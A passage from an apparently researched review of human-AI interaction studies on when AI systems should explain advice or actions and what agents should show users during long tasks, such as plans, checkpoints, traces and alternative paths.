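Both halves got better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. The gap between the halves looks wider on the full task, where correct choices rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower. The higher half also trusted and liked the AI less with cognitive forcing, while the lower half's ratings didn't change significantly.

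### Letting people choose their explanations

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing explanations on request, because its participants always saw the AI's advice. The 306 participants first judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, then saw the advice of an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their decision. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the features that mattered most to the prediction and the smallest change to the application that would reverse it.

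Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat. The first group picked questions from a script. The second did too, but the chat also steered them towards the features they had named as reasons for their own answer. The third could type any question to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.

| | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer | Final accuracy | Average time |
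|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with a language model | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

With every kind of interface, people were much more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They were significantly more likely to do this with the language model than with the dashboard. Only the scripted chat significantly increased switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups, even though people with the language model spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with no explanations.

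He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something better than one does. The group with the language model was the worst of the four at naming the features that drove the AI's predictions. The explanations also gave people little to check the advice against, since knowing that a model weighted an applicant's credit history heavily doesn't tell them whether the applicant will repay.

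This experiment can't show how often people would ask for explanations, because participants had to view at least two of their choice before they could continue. The results do count against the hope that people will read explanations more critically when they choose which ones to see.

### What interruptions cost

Studies of proactive help give some idea of the drawbacks of unprompted explanations, though most concern help with the user's own task rather than the agent's reasons for its actions. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with PEARL, a support agent that commented on their moves. Four objected to the interruptions. One complained that it "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another that it gave feedback on changes they hadn't finished making. They rarely minded the content, and several liked the agent's explanations when they had sought them out. The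 sample is too small to show how common this reaction is, but an agent that waits for someone to finish a step would avoid at least the second complaint.

Users can also take unrequested help as a comment on their ability. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation with help from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Unrequested help made them feel more threatened, as measured with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". People who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or to use the tool again. The effect was small for ChatGPT, where whether people had asked for help explained less than 1% of the variation in threat. It was considerably larger for the colleague.

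A second experiment by Harari and Amir, with 571 people, weakens the case for Horvitz's middle option. Participants found an AI that asked permission before helping just as threatening as one that had already produced a draft. If the same is true in practice, a polite question threatens users as well as taking a few seconds to read. However, both experiments measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, and an offer to write someone's slides probably feels more threatening than a note about a fare.

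People seem to mind unrequested help less when they have set its timing themselves. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, gave 66 people a series of sliding-block puzzles, each with a budget that fell by 1 cent every second and by 5 cents for every move the AI made. A third of the participants had no AI, a third could press a button for help, and a third chose before each puzzle how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in.

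People made similar progress and had similar budgets left with the button and the timer. They rated the AI more helpful with the timer (5.0 against 4.1 out of 7), but the difference was significant only after Luo and colleagues controlled for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Preferences varied with how people worked. Of the people who had no AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves said they would want help only on request, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error said they would want it after failed attempts.

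The AI in these puzzles always followed a shortest route to the solution, but it never explained its moves. Five participants said that it should. Others thought its moves were random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Evidently, people can distrust an assistant that makes no mistakes if they can't see how its moves lead to the solution, and they may not think to ask for an explanation.

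Liu and colleagues tried to detect when people needed help by tracking their skin conductance and mouse movements. While 32 participants answered general-knowledge questions, a system used these signals to estimate mental overload and offered help in a pop-up when the estimate crossed a threshold. Participants who accepted could select part of the question for a language model to explain.

The system changed its threshold for offering help after every question. It lowered the threshold sharply if the person had answered wrongly without being offered help, and raised it sharply if they had declined help and answered correctly. For comparison, the system sometimes changed the threshold at random or in the wrong direction. When the changes followed the rules, accuracy rose from 41% to 62%, and the share of cases in which the system missed a need for help fell from 50.9% to 22.9%.

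These are large effects for a change in timing, though the threshold also affected how often people got help. The experiment doesn't show that offers work better than a help button, because the system initiated the help in every condition. The system also adjusted its threshold by checking whether each answer was correct, and an assistant that already has the correct answers would have little need for skin measurements.

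If need is this hard to estimate, designers can let users set how proactive an assistant should be. In the early research for *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a person played the part of the assistant, and participants said afterwards that they wanted to control when it stepped in. One said the amount of help they wanted could change within a session. The designers settled on three modes, in which the assistant stays silent, asks or helps. LookOut had essentially the same options in 1999, but the newer design gives users more control over which one applies.

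### Explaining when the user has doubts

Srinivasan and Thomason instead used low trust as the sign that a user needed an explanation. Participants worked through 30 problems, and after each one they saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was 4 or lower, the next recommendation came with three or four sentences supporting it, and participants had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. Other participants always saw these explanations, or never did. The researchers ran the experiment with laypeople answering science questions, once with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate and once with an overconfident one, and with doctors making diagnoses.

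The explanations were meant to stop people from rejecting good advice. When trust was low, they reduced underreliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. The sum of underreliance and overreliance also fell by 9% to 38%, so the gain didn't come from people accepting all advice.

Always showing the explanations was less useful and sometimes harmful. It made the doctors' decisions less accurate. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, it led people with low trust to reject more of the AI's right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation saw many misleading ones and stopped taking explanations seriously.

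The 15-second wait may have caused part of the improvement over giving no explanations. In a separate experiment, people with low trust did no better after seeing a 10-second message that the AI was thinking. But that delay came before the recommendation, so it gave them no extra time to consider the advice.

The same approach also worked when trust was high. When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its recommendation might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10% to 23%. A forced 10-second pause after the recommendation also helped at this level of trust. Explanations on request would probably do little here, since people who trust an AI that much have the least reason to ask.

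Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the experiment on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. Underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with the adaptive explanations and 65.1% without them. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without.

An agent that argues for its answer whenever the user doubts it could also do harm. The simulated AIs in these experiments were right on 64% to 71% of the problems, and people learned the correct answer every time, so their doubts had some basis and bad explanations had consequences. If the agent were less accurate and users got no feedback, it might mostly talk them out of justified doubts. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

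It is also hard to measure how much someone trusts the agent. Asking for a rating after every step would itself interrupt the user. The researchers tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, such as the AI's recent accuracy and confidence, but the estimates correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (between 0.25 and 0.51). The estimates were also poor at identifying moments of very low or very high trust, when the explanations were supposed to appear.

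An assistant can often determine the consequences of an action more easily than the user's state of mind. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, recommends that requests for clarification depend on how uncertain the system is and what would follow from a mistake. An unclear object may only need a second look, while operating a connected device may require the user's explicit permission. The survey also warns against assuming that every suggestion a user accepts was helpful. An AI travel agent may not be able to tell whether its user is doubtful, busy or bored, but it has the fare conditions. It can volunteer that a ticket is non-refundable and wait to be asked before explaining why it prefers one airline to another.

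## Should an explanation come before or after the AI's answer or action?

An agent that recommends a flight can explain its reasons before or after it names the flight. The order changes what the user reads first, but the user can reject the recommendation either way. If the agent also acts on its choice by buying the ticket, the order can also affect whether the user has a chance to stop it.

### What early and late explanations can do

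An early explanation tells users what to expect, so that a sudden lane change or an unfamiliar airline doesn't surprise them. It also lets them object, if the system waits for a reply or has a stop button. But it may anchor them, biasing their later judgement towards the first information they get. For example, a traveller who reads that the agent chose a flight for its short layover may judge the flight by its layover and not check the date.

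An explanation that comes after the answer or action can account for something the user has already seen, such as a higher fare than expected. But it may only offer reasons that make the result look sensible, whether or not those reasons helped produce it.

Timing also affects whether checking is worthwhile, because once the agent has acted, finding an error saves only what the user can still recover. The list of rejected flights was worth reading before payment, when the traveller could still switch to a better one. After the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, the list only helps the traveller decide whether to use the agent again.

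The evidence on anchoring is mixed, and most of it concerns the AI's answer rather than its explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made one estimate alone and a second after seeing the AI's estimate. In the second, they gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own first one, whether this made them more accurate or less, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, started from the hypothesis that early information anchors people more, but it also cites an experiment that found no anchoring. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that was originally reported to show little difference between giving people the AI's recommendation immediately and asking for their own judgement first. They found that reliance was closer to the ideal when people judged first, though people weren't necessarily better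 at telling which recommendations to follow.

People may also not read late explanations. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) often spent little time on the AI's explanation, especially when the AI had confirmed their first choice. So if the user and the AI make the same mistake, the user will probably pay the least attention to a late explanation when it could be most useful. De Zoeten measured trust at several points while people used an AI system and found that explanations of single results helped only when a result had violated people's expectations. Even then, the explanations didn't restore all of the lost trust.

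### Explaining a biased AI

In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) compared early and late explanations in a study of 303 people. Participants saw explanations before the AI's output, after it, both times, or not at all, and the AI's performance was either biased or unbiased. The researchers measured perceived trust calibration (whether people felt that their trust matched what the AI could do), understanding of the system, and satisfaction with the interface.

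Explanations given beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while those given afterwards worked better when it wasn't. Perhaps an early explanation prepares people to look for bias, which helps less when there is none. People who saw both tended to report the best calibration whether or not the AI was biased, though this raised concerns about redundancy.

Perceived calibration is a self-report, so these results don't show that anyone relied on the AI more appropriately. Someone could accept most of an AI's wrong outputs and still sincerely report trusting it the right amount. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) later described the result as more accurate trust calibration, which a self-rating can't establish.

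The advantage of giving both explanations isn't purely due to timing either, because people in that group had more to read. The difference between biased and unbiased AI is also hard to apply in design, because developers often don't know that their system is biased, and if they do, they have better options than changing when the explanation appears.

### Robots that explain before they act

Zhu and Williams (2020) studied a robot that announced its actions in advance. Participants played a computer game in which they spent four colours of resources to clear a board, while a robot behind them collected one colour at a time. They had to turn around to see which colour it was collecting. Each participant played three sessions of up to ten minutes. The robot gave no explanations in one session, said what it was about to do in another ("I am going to collect red resources"), and in the third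 also said why (the player was running low on red and might need a lot of it).

After each session, participants answered 14 questions about what percentage of the time the robot would be dependable, predictable and so on. Cameras recorded how often they turned round to watch it. Of the 32 participants, 21 provided usable trust data and 17 had video recordings. The averages come from Zhu's (2020) fuller account, *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust*.

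| | No explanation | "What" | "What" and "why" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 10 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Share of time spent watching the robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Zhu and Williams assessed these differences with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if there is an effect and if there isn't. The trust data were about 223 times more likely if the explanations had an effect, which is very strong evidence. The ratio for time spent watching was 1.05, which is no evidence either way, but a separate comparison between full explanations and none gave a ratio of 23 in favour of less watching with full explanations. The trust data were inconclusive on whether adding the reason helped (1.3), and several participants found the longer version wordy.

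The trust result is less impressive than the ratio of 223 suggests, because three of the 14 questions were about how often the robot would provide feedback, provide appropriate information and communicate with people. A robot that talks will score higher on these. A rise of 5.4 points on each of the three would have produced the whole difference between no explanation and the full one, even if answers to the other 11 questions hadn't changed. The three questions probably contributed less than that, but they could still account for a large part of the effect.

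Participants watched the robot less when it made announcements, but this is also ambiguous. Some said that they turned round more in the silent session because they had no other way to find out what the robot was doing. The announcements meant they didn't have to look, which is useful if the announcements are true. But the experiment didn't deliberately include cases where the robot announced one colour and collected another, so it can't show whether people who stop looking would miss such an error. It also had no session with explanations after the action, so it is evidence for explaining but can't show whether explaining before the action is better than explaining after it.

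Stange and Kopp (2021), in *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, compared the two timings in a preregistered study of a social robot that behaved in an undesirable way. People found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it beforehand, although Stange and Kopp had expected this to improve people's impressions. In exploratory analyses, people who got the explanation beforehand were less uncertain about what would happen next, but they also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less keen to interact with it.

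One possible reason is that a warning about something unwelcome is frustrating if you can't prevent it. The lower trust may be appropriate, since users should probably trust a robot less when it is about to do something they wouldn't want. An explanation afterwards that makes the same behaviour more acceptable may do so by justifying it.

### Cars that explain before or after a manoeuvre

The best-known evidence for explaining early comes from a driving simulator study, *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019). In it, 32 people each took four drives in a simulated self-driving car, with three unexpected events per drive. The car explained nothing on one drive, gave its explanation seven seconds before acting on another, and gave it within a second after acting on a third. On the remaining drive, it announced the action and asked for permission seven seconds later.

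People trusted the car most when it explained beforehand. Their trust ratings were significantly higher than when it gave no explanation (p = .013), explained afterwards (p = .018) or asked for permission (p = .04). Anxiety and mental workload didn't differ significantly. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary report on eight participants, gives average trust of 5.9 out of 7 when the car explained beforehand and 5.6 for each of the other three drives, though none of its results were significant.

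Du and colleagues also point to earlier driving studies. Three found that explanations given before the car acted improved trust or acceptance. In another, the car explained afterwards why it had asked the driver to take over, and people understood the request better but didn't trust the car significantly more. Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, concluded in a University of Michigan (2019) announcement that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts.

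That is too strong, because the four simulator drives differed in their events as well as in timing, although the wording of the explanations followed the same pattern. Before acting, the car explained that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle, rerouting around traffic and stopping for an approaching police car. After acting, it explained a detour and two lane changes, one of them around a truck that had stopped abruptly. People may have been more comfortable with the manoeuvres on one drive than on another. The two drives that participants ranked highest for trust both included the approaching police car, and the two they ranked lowest both included a lane change to avoid a parked police car.

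Even if the events were identical, an early explanation would carry extra information. An explanation given seven seconds before the car reacts to an obstacle shows that the car detected it in time, which a later explanation doesn't show even if the car detected the obstacle just as early. Some of the benefit of early explanations may therefore come from this evidence of the car's competence, which designers can't separate from the timing.

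The simulator study also can't show whether early explanations help people catch mistakes, because the car behaved reasonably in every event, participants couldn't take the wheel, and Du and colleagues measured only attitudes. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the drive on which they could veto the car's actions than to the drive with only an announcement, and they thought the car seemed less intelligent when it asked. For a payment or another action that is hard to undo, the reason to explain first is therefore that the user can stop it, and these trust ratings are a poor measure of how valuable that is.

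*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) controlled the content better by playing the same recorded message to 41 people in a virtual-reality car, either as soon as an event began or 20 seconds later. It did this for two events, a longer estimated journey time and a blocked drop-off point, both while the passenger was using a phone. Passengers rated each message from 1 to 7.

| | Longer journey: immediate | Longer journey: delayed | Blocked drop-off: immediate | Blocked drop-off: delayed |
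|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Appropriateness | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Usefulness | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or wait | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The delay made messages much less disruptive and more appropriate without making them significantly less useful. Trust didn't differ significantly for either event. This is close to a test of timing alone, but it compares two late timings, since both messages came after the event had begun. The emergency-vehicle event gives a sense of how noisy the ratings are. Passengers heard the same message at the same moment on both rides, yet their interruption ratings differed by about half a point (p = .036), more than either difference in trust in the table.

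Timing also includes whether a car should display explanations constantly or only in risky moments. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested this on real roads and found that limiting explanations to risky moments could help passengers who felt overwhelmed. *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review of 59 articles, recommends explaining before the car acts but describes the best moment as unsettled.

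Bairy and colleagues tried to measure how much notice people need. In a simple game, 17 people saw the name of a colour and had to steer towards coins of that colour. They took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond, which the researchers see as support for a three-second window that their earlier model had predicted. However, the experiment didn't vary how much notice people got, and with that average, some responses probably took longer than three seconds. The cues were also single-word instructions rather than reasons. Three seconds might be enough to react to "Stop!", but a traveller who has to read why an agent wants to buy a ticket and decide whether to object will need much longer.

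### When the order changes a language model's answer

Asking a language model to explain before it answers can change the answer. The model writes its text in order, so only reasons written before the answer can influence it, although the model might have given the same answer without them.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) measured the difference with three small models that made choices about affordable housing. Each model gave its choice alone, before a rationale, or after one. The table shows how often adding the rationale changed the choice.

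| Model | Choice first | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The choices changed more often when the rationale came first, most of all for Gemma. A fifth of Phi's choices changed even when the rationale came second, so order doesn't explain all of the changes. The experiment had no human users, and a changed choice isn't necessarily a better one. But it shows a problem for studies of timing, because if researchers tell a model to explain before answering for one group of users and after answering for another, the groups may see different answers as well as a different order.

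Chatbots that show their reasoning as they work put it before the answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this format with hiring decisions. Some participants watched brief or extensive reasoning appear at 20 words per second before the AI reached its conclusion. Others saw only a message that the AI was thinking, which lasted as long as the brief reasoning so that waiting time couldn't explain any difference between them and the brief-reasoning group. Seeing the reasoning increased trust, but people made less use of knowledge that only they had. This looks like anchoring, but no participants saw the reasoning after the conclusion, where it might have had the same effect.

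No study seems to have directly tested the effect of this order with language models yet. Researchers would need to generate each answer and explanation once, then show the same text to some people with the reasons first and to others with the answer first. They would also need to include wrong answers and count how many people accepted them. To test an agent's actions, they would need to keep the action the same too, and record separately whether people noticed a mistake and whether they could still stop it.

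## What should an agent show during a long task, and when?

Most experiments on explanations involve one answer and one decision. An agent arranging a trip may take dozens of steps, and even a low error rate adds up over that many. An agent with a 3% chance of error at each of 20 independent steps has about a 46% chance of making at least one error (1 − 0.97²⁰). To finish 95% of such tasks without an error, it would need an error rate of about 0.26% per step.

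In real tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that misreads a meeting date in its second step will then search for flights and hotels on the wrong dates. Early errors are therefore worth catching before the agent builds more work on them.

Reviewing every step removes much of the benefit of delegating. Suppose the Lisbon trip takes the agent 20 steps and would take the traveller an hour to arrange by hand. Reviewing a step takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. Mistakes in five of the steps, such as entering the dates and paying, would be expensive. These figures are invented, apart from the 3% error rate from above.

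| What the traveller reviews | Time spent | Chance that any error gets through | Chance that an expensive error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 min | 46% | 14% |
| The five expensive steps | 10 min | 39% | 3% |
| All 20 steps | 40 min | 11% | 3% |

Reviewing everything leaves the traveller with only 20 of the 60 minutes they hoped to save. Reviewing only the five expensive steps protects them just as well against expensive errors, but leaves many small ones. This only works if someone can tell which steps are expensive, and an assumption the agent never mentioned is harder to recognise than a payment.

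An agent can show its work in five main ways, which designers can also combine.

| What the agent shows | Example from the Lisbon trip | What the traveller can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A plan to approve | A list of the searches and bookings it intends to make | Everything |
| Checkpoints | A pause before it pays for the flight | The next action |
| A running trace | A live log of the pages it opens and the options it compares | Whatever it hasn't done yet, if the traveller is watching |
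| Flagged choices | A note that it took "walking distance" to mean 20 minutes | That choice, before much work depends on it |
| A final summary | The finished bookings, with reasons | Only what is refundable |

### Approving a plan

A plan is quick to read and easy to correct because the agent hasn't done anything yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reading and correcting a plan helps. In the study, 248 people recruited online used an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a plan, then turned each main step into one action.

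About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the rest had to use it as it was. Separately, about half went through the actions one at a time and could approve each, give feedback on it or replace it with their own. For the others, the assistant carried out the whole plan automatically. The table shows how often each of the four resulting groups got the correct result.

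| Task | Original plan's quality (out of 5) | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair appointment | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Return flight | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
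| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement had a significant overall effect on how often the result was correct, but editing the plan did help with the currency exchanges. The original plan put both exchanges into one step, so the assistant carried out only one. Splitting the step solved this, but most people didn't notice the problem. The plan mentioned everything they had asked for. It was wrong only because of how the assistant turned steps into actions, which the tutorial had explained.

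When the original plan was correct, editing tended to make it worse. Average plan quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and people who could edit the plan for the alarms got significantly fewer correct results.

Editing didn't make people better at judging the plans either. He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time on average, about what someone would score by trusting all six plans. Depending on the group and the task, participants trusted the perfect plans 75% to 97% of the time, but distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

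This measure makes people's judgement look worse than it was on some tasks and better on others. The credit card plan was flawed, but with no user involvement it still produced the correct result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the outcome. The plan for Japan was perfect, but it almost always led to the wrong result. All the flawed plans were also for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

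In the trip to Japan task, the assistant often started carrying out the plan and then chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request, an error that the plan itself couldn't reveal. People who reviewed the assistant's actions got significantly more correct results on this task. Among the 717 cases in the study by He and colleagues with a perfect plan, 235 still ended in the wrong result, nearly always because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. The study also measured whether people's trust in the execution matched its result, and found no significant difference between the groups (64% to 66%).

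Involvement also made the work more demanding and people less confident in the stage they had been involved in. The study was meant to take half an hour, and the researchers paid people for an extra ten minutes if they reviewed both the plan and the actions.

Participants earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, and they couldn't return to the plan once execution had started, even if they noticed a missing step. The study also used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models. Better models would presumably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have less to fix and more good plans that their edits could make worse. A plan is still a good place to correct a misunderstanding of the request, but a user's approval is weak evidence that the agent will carry out the plan correctly.

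### Checkpoints and running traces

In He and colleagues' experiment, the groups that reviewed actions had a checkpoint at every action, but more than three quarters of their trips to Japan still went wrong. People had to compare the assistant's chosen itinerary with 11 separate details in the request, including a hotel budget and a fixed date for one of the sights. A pause lets the user stop a mistake but doesn't make the mistake easier to see. A checkpoint before booking would be more useful if it listed the requirements and showed which ones the itinerary met.

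A running trace shows more than a checkpoint and doesn't interrupt users, but they have to watch it. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 employees of a large technology company who regularly used agents. Ten often watched the agent work to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the traces hard to follow and felt that watching wasted their time. One who couldn't evaluate the agent's work said, "I basically trust it."

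A trace can also reassure people who do read it. The plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* looked plausible, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar problem with records of what an agent had done on a computer. Participants who accepted a wrong result most often said that the process had seemed reasonable. Others said that the agent had provided evidence. Every participant had at least one task where they couldn't tell from the record whether the answer was right. They wanted an overview with details they could open, and they wanted to see what the agent had failed to find and what else it could have done.

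The format of the trace may matter too. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a language model's reasoning to 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering problems in each format, and the researchers kept only the problems where all six answers were correct. They then inserted one error into some of the solutions. Participants had to pick the step with the error or say there wasn't one.

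| Format | Found the step with the error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The majority answer from five attempts, with one attempt's reasoning | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
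| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

People liked the format that starts with a plan best, but it was one of the worst for finding errors. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they found the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler reasoning is easier to check than plans or smaller questions, but their results only partly support this. People found errors almost as often with the smaller questions as with plain reasoning, and the smaller questions did worse mainly because they led to more false alarms.

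That difference could also be due to chance. Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, and only some of those solutions were correct. With about 25 correct solutions per format, rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would mean two and five false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could have helped them spot the error in another. In the factual questions, the researchers inserted errors into only two of the formats, so the formats weren't tested on the same mix of problems.

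The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so the study can't show how people would cope with an agent's trace of several hundred lines. But it gives designers another reason not to base their designs on users' preferences. False alarms would also matter more in a long task. A reader who wrongly suspected 7.7% of correct steps would raise about 1.5 false alarms on average over 20 correct steps, and one who wrongly suspected 20.8% would raise about four. These rates come from judgements of whole solutions, so the rates for single steps could be quite different.

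### Flagging choices while the agent works

A request always leaves some details open, and the agent's choices about how to fill them in are some of the most important things in a trace. For example, a traveller who asks for a hotel within walking distance hasn't said how far they are willing to walk. If the agent assumes 20 minutes, it can make no errors and still choose a hotel that doesn't suit them.

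Pu and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, built an assistant called Sidecar to make such choices visible. It sits beside the main agent's chat and reads the agent's trace and output as the agent works. It lists decisions that the user's instructions left open, such as the formula an agent used to calculate how many dishes a party needs, and suggests further directions. Users can open these or ask questions about them. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, and its suggestions appear as small text below the chat rather than as pop-ups.

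The researchers tested Sidecar with 16 people at a large technology company. Eight built web applications and eight made short videos. Each spent about 15 minutes on a task with Sidecar and 15 minutes on a similar task without it. Each wait for the agent typically lasted a little over a minute.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
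| Waits during which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The ratings are medians, and all three differences were significant. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions they didn't want. One said that without Sidecar, they didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. Another stopped a run early after Sidecar flagged that the agent had departed from the instructions.

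These are promising reports, but Pu and colleagues didn't measure deference. They didn't count how many unwanted decisions the agents made or what share people caught with and without Sidecar. Time in the agent's tab is a poor substitute, since many participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code. Five participants also said Sidecar's novelty had affected how much they engaged with it.

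The doubling of mental demand is a serious drawback if the user delegated the task to save effort. Participants didn't mind thinking about their own project, but they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One said Sidecar kept offering something new to think about while they were still following up its last suggestion. A designer with no coding background had deliberately left the algorithms to the agent and didn't want to hear about them. She would rather have known where it got the spacing and the font. Whether a choice deserves the user's attention therefore depends on which parts of the task they care about and how serious a mistake would be.

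An agent can also ask about a choice instead of reporting it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a programming agent that asks the programmer design questions as they come up. It keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each decision into tests for whether the code follows it. In a study with 14 programmers, this helped keep the programmer and the agent in agreement about the design. Asking guarantees that the user sees a choice before the agent acts on it, but it brings back the interruptions that people hoped to avoid by delegating.

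### Showing the paths an agent didn't take

The alternative is to let the agent finish and then show what would have happened if it had chosen differently. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium visit for 50 children and 6 adults. The agent finds a price, and the teacher checks it against the aquarium's website and approves the purchase. But the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the door. An ordinary summary of the agent's actions wouldn't have shown the teacher that the price depended on residency.

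The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested this idea on data analysis, where different reasonable methods can produce different results. Their 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each worked on two questions, such as whether larger groups of capuchin monkeys are more likely to win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine analyses based on choices that experts considered defensible, with results ranging from negative to positive. Participants stated their beliefs before and after reviewing either one analysis or several.

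With no single right answer, the researchers couldn't count accepted errors. Instead they measured the weight people gave to the result they saw:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (result shown − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. People who saw only one analysis always got the lowest or the highest of the nine results, so a large weight meant that they had moved far toward an unusual result.

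Seeing several analyses reduced this weight by 0.28 (plausible range 0.15 to 0.41), so the person in the example would move to 3.2 instead of 6. People's final beliefs also tended to be closer to the median of the nine results. They spent 138 seconds longer reviewing the analyses and found the task more complex and the presentation harder to follow. About two thirds preferred the version with several analyses.

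People rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked them what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model that the analysis could have used instead. This is a problem for designs that show users a full trace and rely on them to question it.

The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because an agent that runs one analysis won't always produce the most extreme result. People can also misuse having more choice, and one participant picked the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that three analyses may be a good compromise between one and nine. But they had only 24 people in each of those groups, and every difference between three and nine was small enough to be due to chance.

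Running several analyses takes only computing time, but an agent can't buy three plane tickets and let the traveller pick one afterwards. For a booking, it would have to search, show the alternatives and stop before paying. The teacher could then have seen both the resident and the non-resident price while still able to choose between them.

### Judgement calls with no right answer

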